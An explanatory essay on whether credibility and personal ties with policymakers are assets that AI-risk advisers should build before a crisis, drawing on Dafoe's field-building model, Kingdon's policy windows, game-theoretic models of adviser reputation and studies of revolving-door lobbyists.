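# Credibility and relationships with policymakers as assets built before a crisis

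## What does it mean to treat credibility and relationships as assets?

Governments in an emergency take advice from outsiders but have little time to work out whom to believe. Many people who worry about catastrophic risks, particularly those from artificial intelligence (AI), conclude that would-be advisers should earn trust and make contacts years ahead, while few people in power are interested, and draw on both when the emergency comes. On this view, credibility and relationships are assets in a sense close to the accountant's. They take time and money to acquire, hold their value for a while, and can later serve purposes nobody foresaw.

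Two statements about 2023, when governments abruptly became interested in AI, make it appealing to think of credibility and relationships as assets. In the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), the research organisation's director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote that his staff had in many ways "been preparing for years" for such a moment. Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a new government unit for evaluating the most capable AI models, described its first eleven weeks as work "from a standing start", though it added that it was building on what outside organisations had already done. Together they describe what the asset argument predicts, a government short of expertise meeting outsiders who had prepared. The statements prove little by themselves, because an organisation that has prepared for years will say so in its annual report whether or not the preparation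 changed anything.

### The people who make the argument

The argument is most common among longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. They give special weight to existential risks, which Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2020) defines as risks of extinction or of some other destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Some also suspect that people's choices now will determine more of the future than choices made in most other centuries. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, lists a version of this idea among the arguments about when powerful AI will arrive, framed as the question of how likely it is, before anyone looks at the technical evidence, that we live in the "most important" century.

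Together, these beliefs give a reason to prepare for a crisis that may never come. If a few decisions could have consequences for centuries, even a small chance of improving one of them may justify years of work. Someone who cares mainly about the next decade would need a better chance of success to justify the same work. Dafoe thinks investing in AI governance makes sense on either view, although he wrote his essay mainly for longtermists.

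Part of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with the resources they have. One funder, Open Philanthropy, became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, so documents from 2023 use the old name. GiveWell (2017) recounts that it began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that it has directed more than $4 billion to causes including global health, animal rights, AI safety and the effective altruism community, and the Centre for the Governance of AI lists it as the centre's largest funder to date. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) attributes the change mainly to its growing work with donors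 other than Good Ventures, though its partnership with Good Ventures continues.

### Dafoe's asset-decision model

Dafoe, a political scientist who led the Centre for the Governance of AI when he wrote the essay, describes the value of research in two stages. Research first produces assets. It proves valuable if those assets later help someone, such as an AI researcher, chief executive, general, diplomat or head of state, make an important decision well. The assets he lists include technical solutions, strategic insights, a shared perception of the risks, a more cooperative outlook, competent and well-motivated advisers, and the "credibility, authority, and connections" of those advisers.

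Dafoe calls this the field-building model and contrasts it with the product model, which values research only for its written answers. The product model suits COVID-19 vaccine research, where everybody knows in advance what a useful result would look like. Dafoe thinks it badly undervalues AI governance research, where he estimates that "perhaps ~80%" of the value lies in assets other than the written product. For technical AI safety, he gives the product a larger share, though still less than half.

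The 80% is an uncalculated guess by a man whose own organisation worked to build the field. It also doesn't isolate the value of credibility and contacts, because it has to cover the expertise that research draws in from other disciplines, what the researchers learn, the prestige that research gives thoughtful people, the growth of the researcher network, and the screening, training and placing of junior staff. Someone could therefore accept the figure and still believe that knowing ministers is worth very little.

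The figure also doesn't show how to divide a budget. Dafoe points out, with some irony, that the best way to acquire the other assets may still be to write good papers. Governments similarly award grants for basic research on the merits of the project, but justify the spending by the skilled people and spin-off companies that come with it. If he is right, an institute that gave up research for networking would soon have nothing to earn its contacts' respect.

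Dafoe's main argument for the field-building model is that a plan written many years before a crisis will probably not fit it. He considers a future in which military competition in AI endangers the whole world and states have to agree on some form of control. Such a plan would have to guess how strong governments are, what the danger is and how leaders perceive it, at which points anyone could restrain the technology, and how well the great powers get on. Dafoe predicts that any such attempt is "almost guaranteed to fail". He still thinks the planner gains by trying, and reports having learned a great deal about international control that he would find hard to write down but could apply to whichever case arose. He concludes that most useful advance work consists of building "our competence, capacity, and credibility", so that the people concerned can write the real plan when it is needed.

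Dafoe illustrates this with the attempt to control nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early that the world would need to control them. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on things Wells could not have known, including espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe, the technical details of bomb-making, and the temperaments of a few individuals. The most serious proposal for international control, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of men like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, almost scuttled it. Dafoe judges that Bernard Baruch, who took the American plan to the United Nations, distorted it and argued for it badly. He therefore concludes that experts must be adaptable, cover a wide range of issues, and have "trusted access" to the people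 with power in the room.

The history only partly supports this view. Bush and Oppenheimer had about as much competence, standing and access as scientific advisers ever get, but international control still failed. Groves is a more awkward case, because he had credibility and connections but was wrong. Dafoe notes that Groves did much to convince American leaders that their nuclear monopoly would last a long time, and that he could do so because he alone held the information about nuclear supplies. Credibility and connections give advice more weight whether it is good or bad, so the case for building them depends on the adviser being right.

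### Relationships, credibility and reputation

The loose phrase "trust and connections" covers at least three assets. A relationship is a personal tie that lets an adviser reach a policymaker and be heard. Credibility is a policymaker's belief that an adviser is competent and honest on the issue at hand. Institutional reputation is an organisation's credibility, which can outlast the people in it.

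People can have relationships with policymakers without having credibility, and vice versa. A minister's former colleague may get a call returned within the hour but fail to persuade her of anything technical, while a scientist whom every official would believe may have no way of reaching one before Thursday's meeting. Credibility also varies by subject, so a minister might trust an epidemiologist on how a virus spreads but not on whether to close schools. The two assets also lose value differently. A relationship with one official may be worth little once that official leaves office, which economists would call depreciation, whereas a junior researcher at a respected institute can start with some of the trust that departed colleagues earned, along with any distrust their mistakes caused.

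All of them lead first to access, the chance to put a view to someone who decides. Influence is a difference made to the decision itself, compared with what the government would have decided anyway. The Centre for the Governance of AI could document its access by listing memos, meetings, citations in testimony to Congress, and secondments, which are temporary postings of its staff inside a government department. Influence is much harder to document, because establishing it requires saying what would have happened without the adviser.

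The distinction matters because policymakers do not grant access at random. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) summarises the psychological research as finding that policymakers pay attention to things they already care about or find familiar. A minister who consults an adviser ten times may be consulting someone who agrees with her.

### Policy windows

Much of the urgency in the argument for treating credibility and relationships as assets comes from John Kingdon's 1984 study of American federal politics. Kingdon described three "streams" that run more or less independently: attention to a problem, the development of solutions, and the political motive and opportunity to act. When they come together, a policy window opens, which is a short period in which a government is ready to act on a problem it had neglected. Cairney compares this to a space launch, which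 controllers abort unless every condition is right. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), many windows open, but most close before anyone can exploit them.

Attention shifts quickly from issue to issue, while a serious proposal takes years or even decades to "soften", Kingdon's word for the process in which one person suggests an idea, many others amend it, and the people who must accept it get used to it. Kingdon wrote that once the window opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch".

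This is good support for early preparation, but on Kingdon's account the thing to prepare is a solution. Trust matters indirectly, because softening happens inside networks of people who deal with one another over years. Cairney observes that effective policy entrepreneurs, the advocates who invest their time in getting a proposal adopted, join coalitions partly "to establish trust in the messenger". Relationships are then a means of getting an idea accepted. Dafoe has a more ambitious use for them, which is to have the right people on hand when nobody yet has an idea that fits.

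### Four claims in one

The full claim about credibility and relationships consists of four separate propositions, and each of them can be false:

1. The assets are slow to build.
2. They must exist before the crisis, because nobody can create or borrow them once it has begun.
3. Their owner can actually use them in the crisis.
4. Use, or the mere passage of time, runs them down.

Kingdon's timescale of years and decades applies to proposals, and it shouldn't be applied to people without further evidence. The Centre for the Governance of AI says that one researcher, Lennart Heim, arrived with limited experience and became a leading figure in the field within two years. That is far too long for an emergency that lasts a month, but someone who began when the first signs appeared might be in time.

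A latecomer may be able to borrow credibility and relationships, so the fact that they are slow to build does not prove that they must exist before a crisis. A trusted official can vouch for a stranger, or a government can hire the expert it lacks. Cairney describes comparable short cuts for proposals, in which governments import solutions that other countries have already made acceptable, and advocates who get nowhere in one institution take their case to a more sympathetic one. He warns against expecting too much of either. Some windows of opportunity are also predictable. Cairney cites a quantitative study of Canadian politics by Michael Howlett, which found that elections opened them more often than anything else. An adviser who knows the election date can prepare in time without starting a decade early.

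The third proposition gets the least scrutiny, perhaps because it seems obvious that a trusted adviser will be useful. But it can fail in the crises that matter most. Cairney draws on the political scientist Peter Hall, who studied rare episodes in Britain in which a crisis discredited a whole way of thinking about policy. In such episodes, the old ideas and the people who stood for them lose their relevance. An adviser who had spent fifteen years becoming known for representing the accepted view would then find that this reputation had suddenly become a liability.

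If the fourth proposition is false and the asset never decays, the argument for starting early gets stronger, since whatever an adviser builds will still be there when a crisis comes. If it is true, the asset may decay over time or through use. Decay over time would put people who start too soon at a disadvantage, and those who build slowly and lose quickly would spend most of the time before a crisis maintaining what they have. Decay through use would mean that an adviser should speak seldom and save her credibility for an important decision. But advice can also add to credibility when it turns out well, and people may forget the standing of an adviser who stays silent for years to preserve it.

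### Friedman's rival view

Milton Friedman, the free-market economist, held a theory of crises in which personal trust plays no explicit part. In the preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom* he wrote that only a crisis, "actual or perceived", produces real change, and that when it comes "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". The job of people like himself was to develop alternatives to existing policies and keep them available until the politically impossible became inevitable. (The passage appears in *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023), a blog post critical of him.)

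Friedman and Dafoe agree that something has to be ready before a crisis, but they disagree about what. Friedman wants a written plan kept available, whereas Dafoe expects the plan to fail and wants the planners available. Much of the disagreement depends on how well anyone can specify a solution before the problem arrives. School vouchers and floating exchange rates, both of which Friedman championed, mean much the same from one decade to the next, and a minister can adopt either without having met the economists who support it. International control of a technology that does not yet exist is harder to specify in advance.

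Dafoe concedes in a footnote that the product model becomes more appropriate as a problem comes into focus, grows urgent and demands a written solution. His extreme case is drafting a constitution for an important new institution, though he adds that the drafters' tacit knowledge would still matter. Since a crisis tends to make problems urgent and create demand for text, his account implies that written proposals should gain value just when contacts are supposed to prove useful. Friedman's theory leaves out that, for ideas to survive the years when they are unwelcome, somebody with enough standing to get a hearing has to keep repeating them.

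The two views lead to different predictions. If Friedman is right, governments in a crisis would adopt proposals already in circulation, and it would matter little who wrote them or whether the author knew anyone in office. If Dafoe is right, officials would turn to people first, and proposals would come afterwards, tailored to the circumstances. When the same people have both a written proposal and contacts in government, as established policy institutes often do, the outcome alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Better evidence comes from cases where officials adopted a stranger's proposal or a trusted adviser arrived without a written one.

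The window may also open before either is ready. Cairney reports that British governments enthusiastically took up "prevention", the shift from reactive public services to earlier intervention in people's lives, with only limited discussion of how to do it. The idea was already available, but it often proved too vague to put into practice.

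## How does an adviser become believed, and when is that belief used up?

Credibility is a policymaker's belief about an adviser, and she can change it only by giving him reasons to revise it. Economists study this process with models of "cheap talk", in which speaking takes no money or effort and the adviser cannot prove what she knows. The models are simple enough to work through by hand. Economists can use them to calculate how quickly trust is gained and lost, and to identify when the common saying that trust takes years to build and a moment to lose is false.

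### Friends, enemies and cashing in

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modelled someone who has to decide whether to trust a person of uncertain motives. Suppose a minister faces a series of decisions, and an adviser knows the facts that bear on each one. She may be a friend, who wants what the minister wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. In each round, they both see how much is at stake, she makes a report, and he acts on it as far as he trusts her. He then learns the truth and revises his opinion of her. The stakes may be higher or lower in the next round.

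An adviser who is the minister's friend tells him the truth, but one who is his enemy has to choose between doing damage now and doing it later. She can mislead him once with a lie, but he will find out and stop listening. Telling the truth helps someone she wants to harm, though it also makes him trust her more next time. She may therefore behave like a friend for a long time, until a decision is important enough for her to "cash in" her good name, as Sobel puts it.

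In a simplified case with two decisions, the enemy adviser lies about the first if its stakes are more than half those of the second. Suppose the minister always follows her advice. He gains the full stakes if she tells the truth and loses the same amount if she lies, and she gains whatever he loses. Today's decision has stakes of 30, and a final one with stakes of 100 will follow. If she lies today, she gains 30 and nothing later. If she tells the truth, she loses 30 today but can gain 100 later, a net gain of 70, so she waits. If today's stakes were 60, she would gain 60 by lying and only 40 by waiting, so she would lie at once.

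Governments seldom have advisers who oppose them on everything. A disloyal adviser is more likely to be a company's expert who gives a department years of accurate technical advice, then misleads it about the one rule that would cost her employer a fortune. Sobel's theory also offers a reason for long-term arrangements without binding contracts, since a trusted adviser has a reputation to lose. That supports building credibility early. But a crisis raises the stakes, so it is also when a disloyal adviser is most likely to use her credibility to deceive.

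### How fast belief grows

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the speed at which a good record builds trust. Let p be the minister's belief that the adviser is honest, and q the chance that a dishonest adviser lies in any one round. After a truthful report, his new belief is

p' = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q))

The numerator is the probability that the adviser is honest, since an honest adviser always tells the truth. The denominator is the total probability of hearing the truth, whether from an honest adviser or from a dishonest one who did not lie.

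Suppose the minister starts with a probability of p = 0.5 that his adviser is honest, and thinks a dishonest adviser would lie 20% of the time. One truthful report raises his belief to 0.56, and ten raise it to about 0.90. Imagine 100 advisers, half of them dishonest. After ten reports each, all 50 honest advisers still have clean records, but only about five of the dishonest ones do, so a clean record probably belongs to an honest adviser. One exposed lie takes the belief to zero, and later truthful reports can't restore it, because honest advisers in this model never say anything false.

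The speed depends heavily on q. These are the minister's beliefs after unbroken runs of truthful reports, starting from 0.5:

| Truthful reports | Dishonest adviser lies 2% of the time | 20% of the time | 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.99 | almost 1 |

An adviser who tells the truth when she has no reason to lie proves very little. This makes credibility hard to build in quiet years, which mostly offer small decisions on which a dishonest adviser would also tell the truth. The table holds q fixed, but an enemy in Sobel's game chooses when to lie, so q may be close to zero on minor matters and close to one on a major one. A minister who has heard ten accurate briefings on technical details may therefore know almost nothing about what the adviser will do on a major decision. He learns much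 more when she reports something that damages her own interests, such as a finding that her main funder will dislike.

### When honest advisers make mistakes

Real advisers are sometimes wrong in good faith. *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) describes Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque's later version of Sobel's game, in which advisers have imperfect information. A false report no longer proves that the adviser is dishonest, so a single one cannot destroy her credibility, but a dishonest adviser can also pass off a lie as a mistake.

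The same reasoning applies to competence. Suppose that a good adviser is right 80% of the time and a poor one 50%. A correct call multiplies the odds that the adviser is good by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and an error multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. If a policymaker starts out thinking that an adviser is equally likely to be good or poor, two correct calls raise the probability that she is good to 0.72. One error then cancels nearly all of that gain, bringing the probability back to 0.51.

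The imbalance grows with the standard people expect. If a good adviser is right 99% of the time and a poor one still 50%, a single error cancels nearly six correct calls. The imbalance reverses on questions so hard that even good advisers usually fail. If a good forecaster is right 50% of the time and a poor one 20%, one correct call makes up for about two errors. The saying about trust therefore fits a surgeon doing routine operations much better than it fits someone trying to predict wars.

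A good record also reduces the damage from later mistakes. With the 80% and 50% figures, an error lowers an adviser's credibility from 0.50 to 0.29, but an adviser who starts at 0.90 falls only to 0.78. Credibility resembles savings in this respect, except that using it adds to it when the advice turns out well. The arithmetic therefore doesn't support the idea that every intervention uses up part of a fixed stock of trust.

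### Warnings of rare disasters

People who warn about rare disasters have a harder problem, because in most years nothing happens, whether or not they are right. Suppose an adviser puts the chance of some catastrophe at 10% a year, a sceptic puts it at 1%, and a minister thinks each is equally likely to be right. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 35% (0.9^10) if the adviser is right and about 90% (0.99^10) if the sceptic is. After ten such years, the minister's confidence that the adviser is right should fall from 50% to about 28%.

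The minister has made no mistake, but the adviser may still have been right. If she is right, the chance of ten quiet years in a row is more than a third. After 23 quiet years his belief would be down to 0.10, although a run that long still happens about 9% of the time when the risk is as high as she says.

A catastrophe in the eleventh year would raise belief in the adviser from 0.28 to 0.79. Ministers who had discounted her warnings for a decade might then listen to her about how to respond, but it would be too late to prevent the event.

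For still rarer events, experience provides little evidence for either side. If the adviser puts the risk at 1% a year and the sceptic puts it at 0.1%, ten quiet years only lower the minister's probability that the adviser is right from 0.50 to 0.48. An adviser on such risks keeps her credibility longer, but she cannot earn much by forecasting the disaster itself. She has to earn it by predicting related events that happen more often, such as minor accidents or test results, and the minister has to decide whether that skill carries over to the disaster.

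Specific alarms can damage an adviser's credibility even when they are worth acting on, because most of them may be false. Suppose that 2% of the threats she examines are real, and that she raises the alarm over 90% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 threats, she will correctly warn of 18 and wrongly warn of 98, so about five in six alarms will be false. If a precaution costs £1 million and prevents a loss of £100 million, it is still worth acting on her alarms, because each has about a 16% chance of being true and anything above 1% justifies the expense. But a minister who judges her by the share of alarms that come true will think her a failure. She can protect herself by stating the odds each time, so that he doesn't mistake an alarm for a certainty and can check her forecasts against what happens.

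### Why a well-meaning adviser may shade the truth

The calculations so far assume that good advisers report what they believe. Morris shows that they may not, even if they want only the best decision. In one of his examples, a foreign policy analyst in the Cold War favoured better relations with Cuba but was not soft on communism. Saying what she thought about Cuba would make her look soft, and policymakers would then discount her advice on other subjects. She might therefore argue against better relations, purely to keep that advice useful.

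His model has two rounds. In each, the right policy is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the adviser has a hint that is right more than half the time. The minister can choose any policy from 0 to 1 and wants to get as close as he can to the right one. A good adviser wants the same, while a bad adviser always wants the policy to be as high as possible. After the first round, the minister sees which policy would have been right and revises his view of the adviser before the second.

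Reputation has no use after the second round, so in that round a good adviser reports her hint truthfully and a bad one always says 1. The less the minister trusts the adviser, the more he discounts a report of 1. Both kinds of adviser therefore want to enter the second round with a good reputation.

In the first round, a bad adviser says 1 more often than a good one, so saying 1 makes the minister trust an adviser less even when it is true. Suppose the minister starts with a 0.50 probability that the adviser is good, hints are right three-quarters of the time, good advisers report their hints honestly, and bad ones always say 1. If the adviser says 1 and is wrong, that probability falls to 0.20. If she says 1 and is right, it still falls, to 0.43. If she says 0, it rises to 1 whether or not she is right, because bad advisers never say 0.

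A good adviser whose hint points to 1 thus has a reason to say 0. If enough good advisers do so, the minister will take a report of 1 as a sign that the adviser is bad, so bad advisers also have less reason to report 1. Morris proves that when the second decision matters enough compared with the first, the adviser's desire to appear good keeps the minister from learning anything in the first round.

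With the numbers above, and a bad adviser who cares equally about both rounds, Morris's formulas imply that a good adviser keeps telling the truth unless the second decision matters about twelve times as much to her as the first. Many advisers would never meet that condition. Longtermists might, because someone who expects a decision to affect centuries could easily think it matters more than twelve times as much as an ordinary one. The advisers most anxious to save their credibility for a future crisis are therefore the most likely to be less than truthful now.

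A good adviser is less tempted to hold back when the present decision matters more than later ones, so he has the most reason to be frank in an emergency. But the enemy in Sobel's model also waits for high stakes before he lies. In a crisis, a minister may therefore get unusually honest advice from one person and a very damaging lie from another, and both may have spotless records.

Fear of losing her reputation can make a bad adviser less biased, and keeping track of who has been right can help the minister learn whom to trust. These benefits may be larger or smaller than the loss of candour, so Morris does not conclude that ministers should stop keeping track. Morris also identifies conditions that make honest advice easier. If the adviser can later prove what evidence she had, fear for her reputation can keep her honest. If the minister thinks she might be biased in either direction, then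 in the simple two-answer version neither answer reveals a bias. The minister is also more likely to be able to tell a good adviser from a bad one if the good adviser values telling the truth for its own sake.

The result therefore applies best when nobody can check an expert's judgement and people already suspect the expert of leaning a particular way. An economist from a free-market institute has this problem when the evidence favours a tax cut, as does an environmental group when it favours a ban. Either gains more trust by conceding a point to the other side, so the minister has good reason not to take every such concession at face value.

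### Wanting to look accurate

Advisers also worry about seeming incompetent, and this distorts advice even if nobody doubts their motives. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen found that experts who want to impress a rational listener generally cannot convey everything they know. The listener may be able to learn whether an expert thinks a risk is high or low, but not her more precise estimate, because she would be tempted to adjust it towards whatever makes her look well informed.

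Suppose everyone puts the chance that a new virus will cause a serious epidemic at 10%, and an adviser then finds evidence that it will. She is equally likely to be one of the good advisers described earlier, who are right 80% of the time, or one of the poor ones, who are right 50% of the time. She doesn't know which, so she should treat her evidence as 65% reliable. Because epidemics are rare, she should put the chance of one at only 17%.

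If the minister takes the adviser's reports at face value, the adviser can work out how each report would affect her standing. Announcing an epidemic would leave the minister's belief in her competence at 0.34 on average, because she would probably turn out to be wrong. Saying that there will be no epidemic would leave it at 0.56. If she cared only about her reputation, she would keep the evidence to herself, even though a 17% chance of an epidemic might justify expensive precautions. A minister who understood this incentive would learn nothing from her reassurance.

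This problem differs from Morris's in who gains from speaking. Morris's adviser loses credibility by saying what a biased person would say, even if everyone else agrees with it, while an adviser who wants to look accurate loses it by saying what the listener thinks unlikely. Someone who warns that a danger is imminent and greater than most experts believe may face both problems.

Having a reputation to protect can also make an expert's advice cruder. Davies (2022), in *Why do experts give simple advice?*, compares an expert who tells people to take an action with one who tells them to take it only under a stated condition. The condition makes the advice more accurate if the expert is competent. It also exposes him to a test, because the listener can see whether the condition predicted the outcome. The listener learns nothing about his competence from simple advice. Davies has in mind public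 health officials early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the science was unsettled and the public could not tell which conditions experts had left out.

In one of Davies's numerical examples, the listener initially sees a 25% chance that the expert is competent. Stating the condition raises the chance of a correct decision from 50% to 60%. The listener's estimate of the expert's competence then rises to about 38% if the advice works and drops to about 6% if it fails. Davies assumes that a fall in reputation hurts the expert more than an equal rise helps him. The expert therefore states the condition only if he values a perfect reputation less than about three times as much as one correct decision. Someone who expects to advise for many years could easily value it more than that, and so give worse advice by leaving out the condition to protect his reputation.

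The listener in Davies's model understands the condition easily and can check its predictive potential without effort. Real ministers are short of time, so an expert may leave out conditions simply because nobody would read them. Reputation alone is enough to cause oversimplification in the model, but that is not evidence that it usually does.

### What people do in experiments and surveys

In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) tested some of these ideas in the laboratory by putting volunteers in groups of one adviser and five investors for twenty rounds. Each investor could keep seven units of money or invest them. Investing paid one unit for each person who invested, plus a quality score from zero to five. This beat keeping the money only if the score was at least three and enough people invested, from all five at a score of three down to three at a score of five. The adviser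 received an imperfect estimate of the score and recommended investing or not. Unless the score was zero, the adviser earned ten units if all five invested and two otherwise, and so had a reason to recommend investments that would lose the others money.

Advisers often gave in to that temptation, but less than short-term self-interest would suggest. They held back many recommendations that could have paid them, and investors were more likely to follow advisers who said "invest" less often. This restraint does not seem to have reduced the advisers' earnings. When Cooper and colleagues replaced them with a computer that always gave the advice with the highest short-run payoff for the adviser, the computer earned no more than the people had, and the investors earned less. This supports Sobel's account of reputation as something self-interested people maintain.

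When advisers moved to new groups that knew their history, investors were less willing to follow those who had given more bad advice before. Better information improved advisers' effectiveness more than any other change, including letting investors check afterwards how good the advice had been.

The experiment also showed that people use advice to coordinate. Investors still responded strongly to recommendations when they had exactly the same information as the adviser, because each wanted to know what the other four would do. An adviser could lose standing over a sound recommendation if too few investors followed it. Governments often face similar choices, such as whether to close a border or sign an agreement when the benefit depends on others doing the same. A trusted adviser may help them act together even without giving them new information.

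The participants played for modest sums and received quick, clear feedback, which makes learning about an adviser far easier than it is in a ministry. The results are good evidence that people manage a reputation when they can see its effects, but weaker evidence of how people behave when it takes fifteen years to learn whether advice was right.

Social psychologists arrived at the idea of a stock of trust in a different way. Hollander (1958), in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, wanted to explain why leaders seem to conform to their group's norms yet can change them. He proposed that members build up "idiosyncrasy credit", a balance of others' favourable impressions that lets them deviate from the group's expectations to some extent before the group punishes them. Competence at the group's work, outside status and likeability add to the balance. Deviation reduces it, and the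 group no longer regards someone whose balance reaches zero as a member.

The paper presents a theory based on earlier studies of small groups and reports no new experiment. The theory fits the experience of many outsiders in government, who find that officials tolerate an odd proposal more readily from someone who has already been useful on ordinary business. Hollander also suggests that a high-status member loses less credit than a marginal one for the same deviation, which is similar to the cushion in the competence calculation.

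In Hollander's account, however, people earn credit partly by conforming, whereas the adviser in the earlier examples earns the minister's trust only by being accurate and honest. An adviser who spends five years agreeing with officials may earn the freedom to contradict them, but by then they may have little reason to think her judgement differs from their own. Hollander also warns against simply hoarding credit, because a leader who plays safe can lose status if the group expects innovation. People also build credit separately in each group, so what earns it with civil servants may lose it among fellow researchers.

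The best-known evidence that trust is easier to lose than to gain comes from Slovic (1993), *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*. He found that bad news about the management of a nuclear power station reduced people's trust more than good news increased it. According to the archived data (Slovic, 1998, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*), he gave a questionnaire to people who were easy to recruit, mostly students at the University of Oregon. It described 45 imaginary news events at a fictitious plant in their community, and they rated how much each event would raise or lower their trust in the managers if it were the only one.

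The result may not hold for ministers judging an adviser they have known for years, because the survey asked students to imagine a nuclear plant. Respondents rated each event alone, so the survey could not show whether a bad event does less damage after a long good record, as both Hollander and the competence calculation predict. The size of the gap also depends on which good and bad events the researcher chooses to compare.

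The gap could also arise without any psychological bias. People expect a well-run nuclear plant to operate safely almost every day, so they learn almost nothing from another safe day but a lot from a serious accident. This is the 99% case from earlier, in which one error outweighs nearly six successes. If this explanation is right, people should be more forgiving of advisers on questions where they expect even good experts to fail often, provided the advisers made the difficulty clear beforehand.

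### Where real advice departs from the models

In the simplest models, the truth comes out after every round, whatever the minister did. This rarely happens in policy. If a government acts on a warning and prevents the disaster, the result looks like a false alarm. In the earlier example, the adviser puts the annual risk at 10% and the sceptic puts it at 1%. If precautions halve the risk whoever is right, ten quiet years are 60% likely even if the adviser is correct. After those ten years, a minister who allowed for the precautions would lower his belief in her from 0.50 to 0.39. A minister who forgot about them would lower it to 0.28, penalising her for advice that worked.

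In the models, the adviser is also heard in every round, whereas many real advisers never get a first meeting. The models usually have only one adviser and one listener. A minister with several advisers can compare their answers, which makes a lone liar easier to catch but also lets him choose the answer he prefers. The enemy in Sobel's model is concerned about a minister who remembers her record, but real ministers change jobs. A successor who doesn't know an adviser's record won't distrust her for a bad one or trust her for a good one, unless civil servants or colleagues pass it on.

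In these models, each adviser's reputation depends only on her own record. In practice, officials often judge an adviser they don't know by the reputation of her employer, funder or field. When advisers share a reputation, each one's reward depends less on her own honesty, because part of the harm from her mistakes falls on her colleagues.

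## Do personal connections open doors, and how long do they last?

An adviser can only earn a minister's trust if he hears her advice, so she first needs access to him. People in politics seem to think that connections help her get it, but this is hard to prove because well-connected people tend to have other advantages. A former Senate aide knows senators, but she also knows how a bill gets through a committee, and she may have got the Senate job because she was unusually able. If clients pay her more than other lobbyists, they could be paying for her connections, her knowledge of procedure or her ability.

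The best studies examine cases where a person's connections changed but their knowledge and ability did not. Most are about American lobbyists, because federal law requires lobbying firms to report who pays them and how much. Lobbyists differ from researchers and independent advisers, but they sell their services openly, so their fees can be used to estimate what a connection is worth.

### When a senator leaves office

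Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2010), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, followed congressional aides who had become lobbyists. They added up the value of the contracts each one worked on between 1998 and 2008, and compared this revenue before and after the lobbyist's old boss left Congress. They also compared it with the revenue of lobbyists whose former bosses were in the same party and chamber but stayed on.

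When a senator left office, his former aides' lobbying revenue fell by 24%, or about $182,000 a year for the median former aide, even though they knew as much about health policy or the tax code as before. Revenue had not been declining beforehand. It dropped in the first six months after the senator left and was still about 20% down three years later.

The loss depended on how powerful the politician was. It was 36% for lobbyists tied to a senator on the Finance Committee, 31% for those tied to a senator on the Appropriations Committee, and 35% for those tied to a member of the House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law. Lobbyists whose former boss sat on none of the main budget committees had no detectable loss. Revenue also rose when a former boss joined the Finance or Ways and Means committee. The same tie can therefore be worth little for years and then a great deal, which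 makes it hard to choose whom to befriend long before a crisis.

The Senate result comes from only 88 lobbyists. The study also credits each lobbyist with the full value of every contract she worked on, even if colleagues shared the work, so the $182,000 is a loss to her practice, not a cut in her pay. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues think they probably underestimated the total value of connections, because they measured only the tie to a former employer. For policy researchers, the result may instead be an overestimate, because few of them have ever worked for a senator, and losing touch with an official they meet twice a year should hurt them less.

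The study also can't separate the effect of a relationship from the effect of credibility, because a lobbyist loses both when the senator she worked for leaves office. A senator may answer a former aide's call because he likes her, or because he learned over four years that her briefings were accurate. If credibility matters more, an outsider who has met a senator at a dozen receptions has a much less useful connection than the former aide does.

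### When a lobbyist joins the government

A lobbying firm can also gain a connection suddenly, when one of its lobbyists takes a government job. In *Lobbyists into Government*, Egerod and McCrain (2023) studied 815 American lobbyists who left 412 firms for such jobs between 2001 and 2020. The firms' revenue then rose by 36%, or about $320,000 a year, compared with similar firms.

The extra money came from existing clients paying more, as the firms did not attract additional clients or hire more lobbyists. Egerod and McCrain conclude that the firms sell the new connection as a premium service. This also shows that an organisation can benefit from one person's relationship, at least while that person holds the job. A think tank that sends a researcher into a ministry on secondment could gain in the same way, but with no clients to charge, it couldn't easily tell whether it had.

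The timing might be misleading because, after an election, a new administration may hire from firms that share its politics just as clients decide those firms are worth more. Egerod and McCrain try to address this by matching firms on their characteristics and histories, and by running a further check on lobbyists who entered government after a surprise election result. Some of the 36% could still reflect greater demand for firms that share the new administration's politics.

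A former colleague in Congress was worth more than one in a federal agency, with gains of roughly 40% and 20%. This gap may not hold in an emergency, because the figures cover two decades of mostly ordinary business, when agency officials have to follow rules that an emergency may relax. That matters for crisis planning because ministers and agencies take most of the urgent decisions in an emergency. If ties to them were always worth less, people preparing for a crisis would be building the weaker kind.

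### Whom you know and what you know

In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) compared lobbyists' connections with their expertise. They built a database of about 37,000 people who lobbied the federal government between 1999 and 2008. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if she had donated to his campaigns, and as an expert if she worked on a narrow range of issues.

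Both measures are crude. A donation may come from someone who has never met the candidate, and a junior lobbyist with one client will look like a specialist. But when a politician moved from a committee dealing with health to one dealing with defence, the lobbyists counted as connected to him became more likely to work on defence too. That would be hard to explain if the measure of connections were meaningless.

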